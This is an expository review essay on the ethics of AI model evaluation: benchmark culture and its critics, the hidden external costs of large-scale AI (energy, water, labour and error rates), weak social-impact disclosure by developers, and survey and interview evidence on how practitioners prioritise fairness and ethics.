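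The six assumptions are an interpretation, since a researcher can report accuracy without believing any of them. The study relied on published papers, so it did not observe how developers choose models for use. But its counts show that a developer who consults the literature will find many average scores and little guidance on whom the errors affect.

### How a benchmark steers a field

The habit of ranking methods by a single score grew out of what researchers now call the *Common Task Framework*, which the US defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). DARPA had grown wary of grand claims about artificial intelligence and wanted researchers to work on concrete problems that would help it decide what to fund. The framework spread well beyond DARPA, and beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark became the main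 justification for a new algorithm.

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that this competition also changes the tests. Their example is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2012 a deep network won a contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. This success drew researchers and money to deep networks, which do best with a great deal of data and computing power. As more people worked on them, the field increasingly evaluated models in settings where both were plentiful, which made deep networks look even better. As this cycle repeats, a test with a million labelled examples comes to seem like the natural way to judge a method.

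Which method works best can depend on how much training data is available. For example, a hypothetical method X might reach 80% accuracy with 1,000 training examples and improve no further, while method Y reaches 60% with 1,000 examples and 95% with a million. On a large benchmark Y wins, and researchers abandon X, even though X would work better for a clinic with 1,000 patient records. Dotan and Milli add that favouring settings with plenty of data and computing has political consequences, because it concentrates power in organisations that can afford both, encourages the collection of personal data and uses a lot of energy.

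Deep networks did recognise images better than their rivals. The argument is that this advantage depended on conditions that suited some organisations more than others. Nobody can know how far the field would have gone in another direction with different benchmarks.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's rank on leaderboards, the public tables of benchmark scores, correlates with its commercial adoption. Companies therefore have a financial reason to work on whatever leaderboards measure.

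### Who sets the tests, and who can afford to take them

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the benchmark system as unjust. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, individually defensible practices can add up to oppression even when nobody intends it. They argue that small academic labs help improve scores bit by bit, but mostly rich companies can turn the improvements into products. Researchers who cannot afford the computing stop competing. Those who continue must follow rules they did not write, and the public has to take the resulting scores on trust.

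Their best evidence is that most popular benchmarks for language models measure performance only in English. Kraft and two colleagues had also analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks earlier and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Data are expensive to collect and clean. A developer who pays for better coverage of, say, West African history will gain little on a benchmark with few questions about it, and may decide to spend the money elsewhere, to the detriment of future users.

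Branford and Kraft also describe conflicts of interest. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until the announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated or that o3 was bad at mathematics, but it gave competitors good reason to distrust the comparison.

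"Oppression" is a strong word for what happens to a well-educated researcher who loses a contest, though it fits the users of neglected languages better. Branford and Kraft also do not measure how much benchmarks contribute to the exclusion of small labs, compared with the cost of building large models. They anticipate the objection that some research is expensive, and answer that the expense only seems unavoidable because benchmarks have defined progress so narrowly.

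Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is more concerned with how benchmarks affect science. A score can rise without anyone knowing why, particularly if a team changed the model, the data and the training method at once. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start with an idea about how models work, say what pattern it predicts, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. One hypothetical study tests the idea that language models stick more closely to a topic as prompts get longer. A researcher could do this cheaply, with prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a few older models that anyone can download, and a different type of network for comparison. Reviewers used to leaderboards might demand results on the newest models and a higher benchmark score, which would be expensive to produce and reveal little more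 about the idea.

Opponents reply that researchers can tune a homemade experiment, even unconsciously, until it confirms what they hoped, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks that clear predictions and control experiments protect against this well enough. Another disagreement is about fairness. Some hold that small labs' lack of money is a problem for funding agencies and should not influence what counts as good evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that standards that shut out many researchers also deprive the field of their ideas.

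Researchers have criticized evaluation methods for decades. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into 22 recurring concerns, including that leaderboards tempt researchers to fit their models to the test and to value scores above explanations. If benchmarks remain dominant despite this criticism, either researchers are stubborn or benchmarks serve a useful purpose that critics have not yet found another way to serve.

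### The case for competition

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts all the standard objections to benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, including bias, gaming, the exploitation of data workers and the advantage to big companies. He still thinks benchmarks have been the main way machine learning advances.

One argument for shared tests is that they make claims comparable. Without them, each team picks its own data, and can run its model many times and publish the best result. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) warns of this, and argues that only a test set withheld from the competitors allows a true comparison. Even small changes to a shared test are enough to spoil the comparison. Tox21 is a contest in predicting which chemicals are toxic. A popular collection of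 benchmarks later included its data but divided them differently into training and test sets, so results from different years are no longer comparable, as *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) explains. This matters for ethics as well as science, because a safety claim that outsiders cannot check against a rival's serves patients and regulators poorly.

Shared tests also expose weak methods, and the rankings they produce tend to hold on other datasets. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) reports that when researchers built new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets (CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories), the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt describes a more demanding check, in which researchers assembled a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images and made it as different from ImageNet as they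 could in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, and the ranking was again the same. So researchers who chose a network because it had won on ImageNet were not misled by a quirk of that dataset.

The stable ranking across ImageNet and ImageNot is good evidence against the claim that benchmark winners are good only at benchmarks. It does not answer Dotan and Milli, because ImageNot was as large as ImageNet, so a method that works well with little data would have ranked poorly on both. A stable ranking by average accuracy also does not show whether the winner works equally well for everyone.

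Finally, a public test lets outsiders compete. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, who trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. If the field had judged methods by their inventors' reputations, it might have taken longer to notice the network. Branford and Kraft are right that competing at the top now takes far more money. But removing public tests would not reduce rich companies' advantage, and small labs would lose one way to prove that they have a better method.

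Language models have weakened this defence. Their makers train them on much of the internet, so a high score may only show that a model has seen similar questions before. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam, and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before the test so that all are equally prepared.

A second difficulty comes from combining many tasks into one ranking. In the example below, models are ranked on each of five tasks, and the model with the lowest average rank wins. Model P beats Model Q on three tasks and loses to it on the other two. Then someone enters Model R, which is worse than both on the three tasks P won and between them on the two Q won.

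| Model | Average rank without R | Average rank with R |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Q | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| R | – | 2.6 |

Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the leading models, even though the leading models themselves have not changed. The same problem occurs in elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate, so a company that trains on some of the test data is in effect manipulating the vote.

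Researchers who use machine learning to simulate atoms have proposed reforming benchmarks while keeping the competition. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) calls benchmarks a "force for good" in that field, but recommends retiring them once they are no longer useful, involving engineers and experimentalists as well as model builders in their design, and using several complementary tests instead of one overall score. Buyers would then have to decide how much each test matters, which is less convenient than checking which model ranks first.

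## What is left uncounted when developers measure cost and scalability?

A team choosing between models also compares what each one costs to run and how many users it can serve. But a developer's cost figure includes only what the developer pays. Economists call this the *private cost* and distinguish it from the *external cost*, which falls on people who had no say in the decision.

### What the cost figure contains

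A developer's private costs include computing, staff and data, and the cost per query helps set the price. Most of what AI companies spend goes on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread evenly over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost, which includes electricity.

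Developers have a strong financial reason to get more answers out of each chip and a much weaker one to save electricity. The two goals often align, because a model that needs fewer calculations uses less chip time and less electricity. They conflict when a company could either start immediately with gas generators or wait a year for cleaner power, because leaving equipment idle for a year would cost far more than any saving on the electricity bill.

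The developer pays for the electricity, but others bear the effects of generating it. *Developers want more sustainable AI* (Doerrfeld, 2026) quotes the consultant Pascal Joly, who mentions air pollution from power generation, noise from cooling systems and heavy water use, besides carbon emissions.

When developers outsource labelling and moderation, their accounts include the contractor's fee but not the harm to workers. Labellers mark training examples with the right answers, and moderators remove violent or abusive material. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that companies often outsource this work to underpaid people in insecure jobs, and that it can harm them psychologically.

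The third large omission is the harm that mistakes do to the people affected. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. When a hospital tool used spending to estimate patients' need for care, most of the harm fell on the sick patients it passed over.

### A million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day, such as whether to block a payment, and is wrong 0.1% of the time. Its 99.9% accuracy would beat most alternatives, yet it would still make the wrong decision for 1,000 people every day, or 365,000 a year.

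An obvious safeguard is to have people check some of the decisions. Checking only 1% of them, at five minutes each, takes

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 5}{60} \approx 833 \text{ hours a day}$$

which is a full day's work for 104 people. If they check a random sample, they will come across about 10 of the 1,000 mistakes, and the other 990 people get no help. At $30 an hour, the checks cost $25,000 a day. If each automated decision costs four hundredths of a cent, all million of them cost $400. Checking one case in a hundred by hand is then more than 60 times as expensive as deciding every case by machine, so a manager who wants to lower the cost per decision will look at the checkers first.

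Random checks can estimate an error rate well, but they do little to help the people affected. An appeals process could correct more mistakes with less work. If 2,000 people appealed each day, including half of those wronged, reviewers could correct 500 mistakes in about 167 hours of work. However, people can appeal only if they know a system has judged them and have the time to object. Where appealing is difficult, a manager may wrongly take a low number of appeals as a sign that the system makes few errors.

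Scale favours standard rules because one rule for a hundred countries is cheaper to write and test than a hundred rules, but that one rule may fit many of the countries badly. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the cultural background is fixed, an advantage that a company gives up when it uses a single global rule.

Scale also favours data scraped from the web without asking the people who wrote it. Asking a million authors for permission, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours, and developers' accounts show skipping this work only as a saving.

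Automated checks cost less than human reviewers. Software that detects toxic language tends to flag too much or too little, as Reuel and colleagues point out, but human evaluation is hard to scale and can distress the people who do it. That distress is an ethical reason to automate, since software that filters out the worst images spares moderators from seeing them.

Having people make all million decisions might also make matters worse. Clerks who spent five minutes on each would need 83,000 hours a day, and with a 1% error rate they would wrong 10,000 people instead of 1,000. But clerks differ from one another, so an applicant refused by one may be accepted by the next. A single system is likely to repeat its mistake about the same person, and if many organisations buy it, that person may be refused everywhere.

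### What developers report about social impact

External costs could still influence development if developers measured and published them. To find out how much they do this, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, outsiders alone produced 211, developers produced 17, and 20 contained developers' tests of both their own and other companies' models.

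Annotators scored the reports on seven dimensions of social impact. A report got 0 for omitting the topic or making only a generic remark, 1 for a vague mention of an evaluation, 2 for a concrete result with little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation. For environmental and financial costs, a report could also get a 1 for giving technical details, such as the type of chip, that outsiders might use to estimate the cost. Two annotators independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85.4% of them.

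| Dimension | Developers' release reports that scored 0 | Average score of industry's release reports | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65.1% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 0.30 | 162 |
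| Data and moderation labour | 91.9% | 0.13 | 0 |

First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because their reports got a 0 for every subject they left out, while the third-party average includes only evaluations that someone carried out. Among developers, Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven dimensions, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and xAI's 0.

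Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violent material, gets the most attention from both developers and outsiders. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputation and already manage toxic output as a risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. An offensive answer that reaches the newspapers harms the company, but when a model works slightly worse for speakers of one language, the harm falls mostly on those speakers.

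Reporting on the environment and bias has declined. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly scores:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |

The early scores are based on few models, and newcomers that report little may have pulled down the later ones. But newcomers don't explain the whole decline, because individual companies also report less than they used to. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The evidence of a decline is stronger for environmental reporting than for bias reporting, where the average score recovered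 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies stay silent about it to avoid looking bad. Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers found the interviewees largely through their own contacts, so the interviews suggest motives but don't show how common they are. A score of 0 also doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, since it may have kept the results private.

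Outsiders can test a public model for bias without the developer's help, but they cannot find out how many labellers worked on it, in which countries or on which tasks. They also usually need the developer to tell them where the data came from, how much computing the training took and what it cost. Sometimes even the developer lacks the facts. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't reveal the zip code of their data centre, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact.

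Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on privacy and labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. This is plausible for privacy, because how much personal information a model has memorised is hard to measure, but it is less convincing for labour. A company can count workers, hours and wages without a new method, and the study lists several existing standards for the fair treatment of such workers.

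Information that companies publish after a model's release may come too late to affect anyone's choice. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after the model came out.

### What companies disclose about energy and water

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also points to weak disclosure. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. New indicators and newly added companies may account for some of the fall. But AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2025, 10 of the 13 developers disclosed none of the key environmental figures.

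Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (August 2026) reported that neither company publishes emissions data, targets for reducing emissions or sustainability reports, though both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The 2026 reports from the largest cloud companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, show rising emissions and water use, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). The reports are hard to compare because there is no common standard. Amazon reports the best water efficiency but does not disclose its electricity use. Google gives no companywide figure for water efficiency because, it says, a global average would hide its attention to local risks. Microsoft has begun to publish water and power figures for individual data centres.

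Only Meta discloses the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, calculated from Meta's 2025 figures that this was about 24 times the amount its data centres used directly. If other companies had the same ratio, a report covering only on-site use would leave out 96% of the total. Companies are also replacing cooling systems that need a lot of water with ones that need more electricity. This reduces water use on site, but could increase total water use if the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels or nuclear power. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, doubts whether it is fair to hold technology companies responsible for water used in generating their electricity, though he thinks asking about it would speed up a move to renewable sources that need little water.

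Figures for a single query can be misleading too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average query at 0.34 watt-hours, but Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase so should company transparency* points out that this excludes training. Google's figure for a text prompt also leaves out training, images and video, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an estimate that running models accounts for 60% of AI's energy use, so excluding training could leave out a large share. Per-query figures also need to be reported with the number of queries, because at 0.34 watt-hours each, a billion queries a day use 340 megawatt-hours and ten billion use 3,400.

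Outsiders try to fill the gaps with estimates. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses energy measurements from open models running on known hardware. It matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it and infers its energy use from theirs. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but only the developer could confirm that the matched models use similar amounts of energy. Open models would be easier to document, yet *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million on the sharing platform Hugging Face disclose any environmental footprint.

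Many developers would like this to change. GitHub, a code-hosting platform, and Yale University surveyed 1,039 of GitHub's US users. According to Doerrfeld's report on the survey, 63% think AI contributes a great deal or a moderate amount to climate change, and 70% want technology companies and employers to do more about environmental impact. Although 63% considered the impact of their own coding small, 80% were interested in tools that would help them write more energy-efficient code. It is easy to express interest in a survey, and we can't tell from these answers how many would accept a slower product or a later launch. But better disclosure could at least fix a problem one respondent complained about, that programmers never see the energy their work consumes.

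### The case for cheapness

Low cost can do a great deal of good. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. A school with $100 could have bought about 330 such answers at the first price and 250,000 at the second.

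Safeguards can also harm people by raising the price of a service. A poor family may have had no tutor before an AI one, whereas a rich family may use it in place of a human. In the example of a million decisions, checking 1% by hand adds 2.5 cents to the cost of each decision, so a charity with a fixed budget for such a service could help only about one sixtieth as many people. Whether the charity should pay for the checks depends on how much good a correct decision does and how much harm a wrong one does, and the cost per query doesn't include either of these.

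The 13-fold figure needs some caution. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and found that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even that is a large gain in access, but a model that answers English science questions cheaply may be much less useful to someone who speaks a neglected language, and the people who live beside a data centre may not be the ones who benefit most from it.

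### Does total use grow faster than unit cost falls?

The total burden is the burden of each task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the energy needed for each task fell 13-fold but people did 20 times as many tasks, total energy use would still rise. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because competition can halve a price without saving any electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. To keep energy use constant, chips would have to do 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity each year as they did the year before. Rising emissions at Google, Amazon and Microsoft suggest that efficiency is not keeping up. Total energy use therefore seems to be growing, even though a given task is getting much cheaper.

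Part of the explanation is that developers put savings toward more and better work. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the price of a given performance falls 13-fold over the same year, the company could afford 52 times as much work of the old quality. But it and its customers also want better work, which may take a larger model or longer reasoning.

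Some critics see this as a case of the *Jevons paradox*, in which greater efficiency makes something so much cheaper that people use more energy in total. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) finds some evidence of it in AI, but notes that its extent is hard to prove because developers publish too little about total use. Growth in use is not enough to prove it, since people might also be using AI more because it has become more capable.

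The number of people wrongly judged can grow in the same way. If a system's error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.02% while its workload rose from one million decisions a day to ten million, it would wrong 2,000 people a day instead of 1,000, even though each decision would be five times less likely to be wrong. The effect on the climate depends only on total emissions, but with mistakes, the risk to each person also matters. So does the chance of getting a wrong decision corrected, which depends on whether the developer hires more reviewers as the system grows.

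## What do AI practitioners report about ethics in their daily work?

Research papers, benchmarks and company disclosures rarely show which tests a team skipped to meet a deadline, or whether anyone objected. To find that out, researchers have to ask practitioners, as they have done many times since 2019. Most practitioners now know about the ethical problems, but many say their employers give them too little time and staff to deal with them.

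### More awareness, low priority

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability in AI products. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies from between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on evidence from people working in industry. The earliest was from 2019.

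Deng and colleagues distinguish between being aware of an issue and valuing it relative to accuracy or speed to market. Awareness has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave its answer) as relevant to their work until a researcher asked them, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people with no responsible AI duties could explain why these things mattered. Most comparisons over time involve different groups of people, so part of the change may come from whom the researchers recruited. Vaast, whose 2025 paper is among the 161, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking ethics seriously.

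Responsible AI work has become more formal. Companies now employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and some have turned improvised checks into routines.

| Activity | Typical findings up to 2022 | Typical findings since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Individual advocates improvised it, often after a public incident | Some companies have set procedures, and some teams look for bias while still defining the problem |
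| Explaining models | Team members invented their own methods | Some companies set explicit goals and run internal audits |
| Documentation | Often missing, with little incentive to write it | For some staff it counts towards their performance targets |

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025, so the new job titles have not ended it.

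Part of the problem is that responsible AI teams often have too few people, especially designers, policy specialists and staff who deal with users, and the existing jobs are often insecure. Managers assign engineers to the main model first, which leaves few to run fairness tests. Staff on responsible AI teams take on work outside their roles, which many studies link to burnout.

Practitioners also report being short of time. The team that builds the model or feature usually sets the schedule and budget, and whoever checks for bias or privacy problems must work within both. Some practitioners said they knew how to run better tests but could do only superficial ones. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners respond by choosing projects with more resources, while others carry on but fear that their reviews are becoming a formality.

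Testing for bias is harder for startups than for large companies, which tend to have a dedicated team. People in small companies told researchers that they saw the point of testing, but that the struggle to survive left little room for it. Startup founders have a better excuse than large companies do, since a startup that runs out of money before launch helps nobody, but people whom their models wrongly turn down are still harmed.

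A paper can count towards the three quarters because a few of its participants complained, so the figure can't be read as a share of companies. Giving ethics a lower priority than building the product is also weak evidence of neglect, because any company will spend more on making a product than on checking it, and the count doesn't show how much checking would be enough.

### How far can we rely on what practitioners say?

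Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two included controlled experiments. Nearly everything we know therefore comes from people describing their own conduct. Interviews work well for learning why someone skipped a test, since the reason is unlikely to be in any record, but they don't reliably measure how often teams skip tests.

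These findings may overstate both how aware practitioners are of ethics and how low a priority it is. A developer talking to an ethics researcher may exaggerate how much they care, and may have learned the right vocabulary from a company policy without working any differently. People who agree to such an interview are probably also more interested in ethics than colleagues who decline. A specialist who wants a bigger team, meanwhile, has a reason to stress how small it is. It is reassuring that so many researchers heard the same complaint about priority over six years, but it would be more so if they had used different methods.

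The samples are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. This affects what counts as ethical awareness. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. That may be fair for privacy, since the Chinese practitioners were less troubled by facial recognition and other surveillance. But narrowing regional income gaps is also an ethical aim, so the two groups may partly have had different ethical issues in mind.

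All nine reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are also assessing their own work. They acknowledge that most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence is therefore weakest for the companies whose models many other developers build on.

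### When fairness competes with other goals

Interviews about particular projects give a better idea of what low priority means in practice. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics, such as accuracy or the F1 score, as a stand-in for fairness. Twelve did little or nothing to evaluate it, and three used metrics designed for the purpose, such as comparing error rates between groups. (A few people fit more than one description.)

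Accuracy is a poor substitute for fairness, since a model can be accurate on average and still have a high error rate for a minority. Some interviewees thought the two were the same thing. "It's all about accuracy," one said. Another had never heard of fairness in this context. Many equated fairness with balanced data. One data scientist worried that his model could not handle customers with incomes above $10 million, because there were so few of them. Another interviewee worried that a medical dataset had more patients than healthy people. These are real statistical problems, but they are not what most people mean by discrimination.

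Boufaied and colleagues also asked what happened when fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. When fairness competed with new features, 16 put the features first, and five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight. One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", while another would postpone a deadline if the data were not fair. A third would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Several said that their clients had not asked for work on fairness, but that they would do it if asked.

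These numbers probably overstate the neglect. Some of the interviewees worked on wireless communication, satellite images or optical detection, where a model may never make a decision about a person, so those engineers may have had no groups of people to compare. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and suggest that the problem is industry-wide. They may be right, but they had roughly one interviewee per country, so they could hardly have detected a regional difference.

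University researchers describe something similar, so commercial pressure may not be the only cause. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, by Fantus, Li and colleagues, reports on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people at five American universities, more than half of them graduate students or research assistants. The participants worked on tasks such as predicting Alzheimer's disease and analysing medical scans. One said that everyone talks about accuracy but "barely anyone mentions the ethical side of it". This fits the priorities that Birhane and colleagues found in published papers. Some engineers may therefore learn to put accuracy first while they are still at university, before a manager sets them targets.

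Most participants had learned what they knew about ethics informally, from papers, supervisors or social media. Some were unsure whether patients' consent covered reusing their data for another purpose. One began to think seriously about ethics only after submitting a manuscript to a leading journal, when most of the reviewers raised it. The researcher seems to have paid attention because the reviewers, like the clients in the fairness interviews, could reject the work.

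In medicine, though, accuracy and ethics are hard to separate. A participant who worried about wrong predictions did so because those predictions could harm patients. Fantus and colleagues describe their study as an exploratory pilot. Focus group participants also hear one another's answers, which may make them sound more united than they are.

### Do practitioners care less than other people?

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the roughly 300 who had experience of developing AI, 24% said they "always" considered ethical principles in their work, 45% said "often", and 12% said "rarely" or "never".

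More than two thirds of the people Baldwin and colleagues asked said they consider ethics at least often, yet 16 of the 26 people in the fairness interviews left fairness out of their decisions. The questions were different, since Baldwin and colleagues asked about nine principles, including privacy, which the law often requires companies to protect. A developer can think about privacy every day and still drop a fairness test when a deadline approaches. It is also easier to consider a principle than to make a trade-off, which means giving something up. And because people like to think well of themselves, some will have rated themselves higher than their colleagues would have.

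In the survey, women were more familiar with the principles than men and reported applying them more often. The gap between women and men was the only difference in average familiarity that remained after a strict correction for chance results, which are more likely when researchers make many comparisons. Differences between jobs may therefore be due to chance. Managers were the most familiar with the principles. Security and privacy specialists knew about data protection but were the least familiar with most of the others, perhaps because people learn the principles their own job covers.

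People who knew the principles better said they considered them more often. Knowing the principles may encourage people to consider them, or people who care about ethics may be more likely to both learn and consider them. Some respondents may also tend to choose high ratings on every scale. About two thirds of the participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came from online forums. The researchers discarded 24 responses that looked AI-generated, but they relied entirely on participants' own accounts of how they behaved at work.

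*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) examines whether practitioners' values differ from other people's. The researchers surveyed 175 practitioners, a representative sample of 743 Americans, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. One type of question was whether a streaming company's developers should put performance or privacy first if collecting more sensitive data about people would let the company predict more accurately which films they would enjoy.

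In one survey, practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important overall than the public did. However, they were more likely to choose fairness over performance, as Deng and colleagues note, while the public and the crowdworkers were more inclined to favour safety and privacy. These results are compatible, because someone who considers every value only moderately important can still put fairness above performance when forced to choose.

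A preference for accuracy therefore does not easily explain why practitioners neglect fairness. If they choose fairness in a survey but leave it out of their projects, their working conditions are probably a large part of the reason. This inference has weaknesses, because the survey and the fairness interviews involved different people, and respondents judging a hypothetical film service faced no pressure from a boss or a launch date. The evidence on practitioners' preferences is also mixed. Deng and colleagues found four surveys of how practitioners rank different values. Privacy came first in all four, but fairness ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two.

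The public's answers also suggest that a team that spends its limited time on fairness may neglect privacy or safety, which many of its users care about more. Views differed by group, with women and Black respondents rating responsible AI values as more important than other groups did.

Surveys seldom record why people choose an option. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) asked for reasons in half-hour interviews with 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. The interviewees discussed three hypothetical manufacturing cases, divided into ten parts. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may use aggressive but legal tactics, and what to do if a scheduling agent's choices burden some groups of workers more than others.

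Roberts and Zarrin expected people to weigh values such as fairness and dignity against each other, but most rarely did. Some argued from the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide. "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" asked a software engineer, referring to Microsoft's note-taking program. Others looked for safeguards, such as having a human make the final decision. Others appealed to the good of society, like the product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Most people kept to one style of reasoning from case to case.

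The customer's right to decide is also an ethical consideration, and human autonomy is one of the 12 values that Roberts and Zarrin took from Jakesch and colleagues. So people who rarely used the vocabulary of responsible AI were not necessarily ignoring ethics. But the comparison with OneNote is weak, because an agent, unlike a note-taking program, may well choose its own tactics for a robbery, and its makers influence which ones it considers. With 11 interviewees and imaginary cases, the study is better at identifying kinds of argument than at showing how common each one is.

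### Teams struggle to measure performance too

Performance testing, like ethics, often gets too little care when companies build products on language models. Van der Maden and colleagues found that 12 of their 19 practitioners began with informal "vibe checks", and that none ran comprehensive benchmark suites to evaluate a finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite research at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate these products and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

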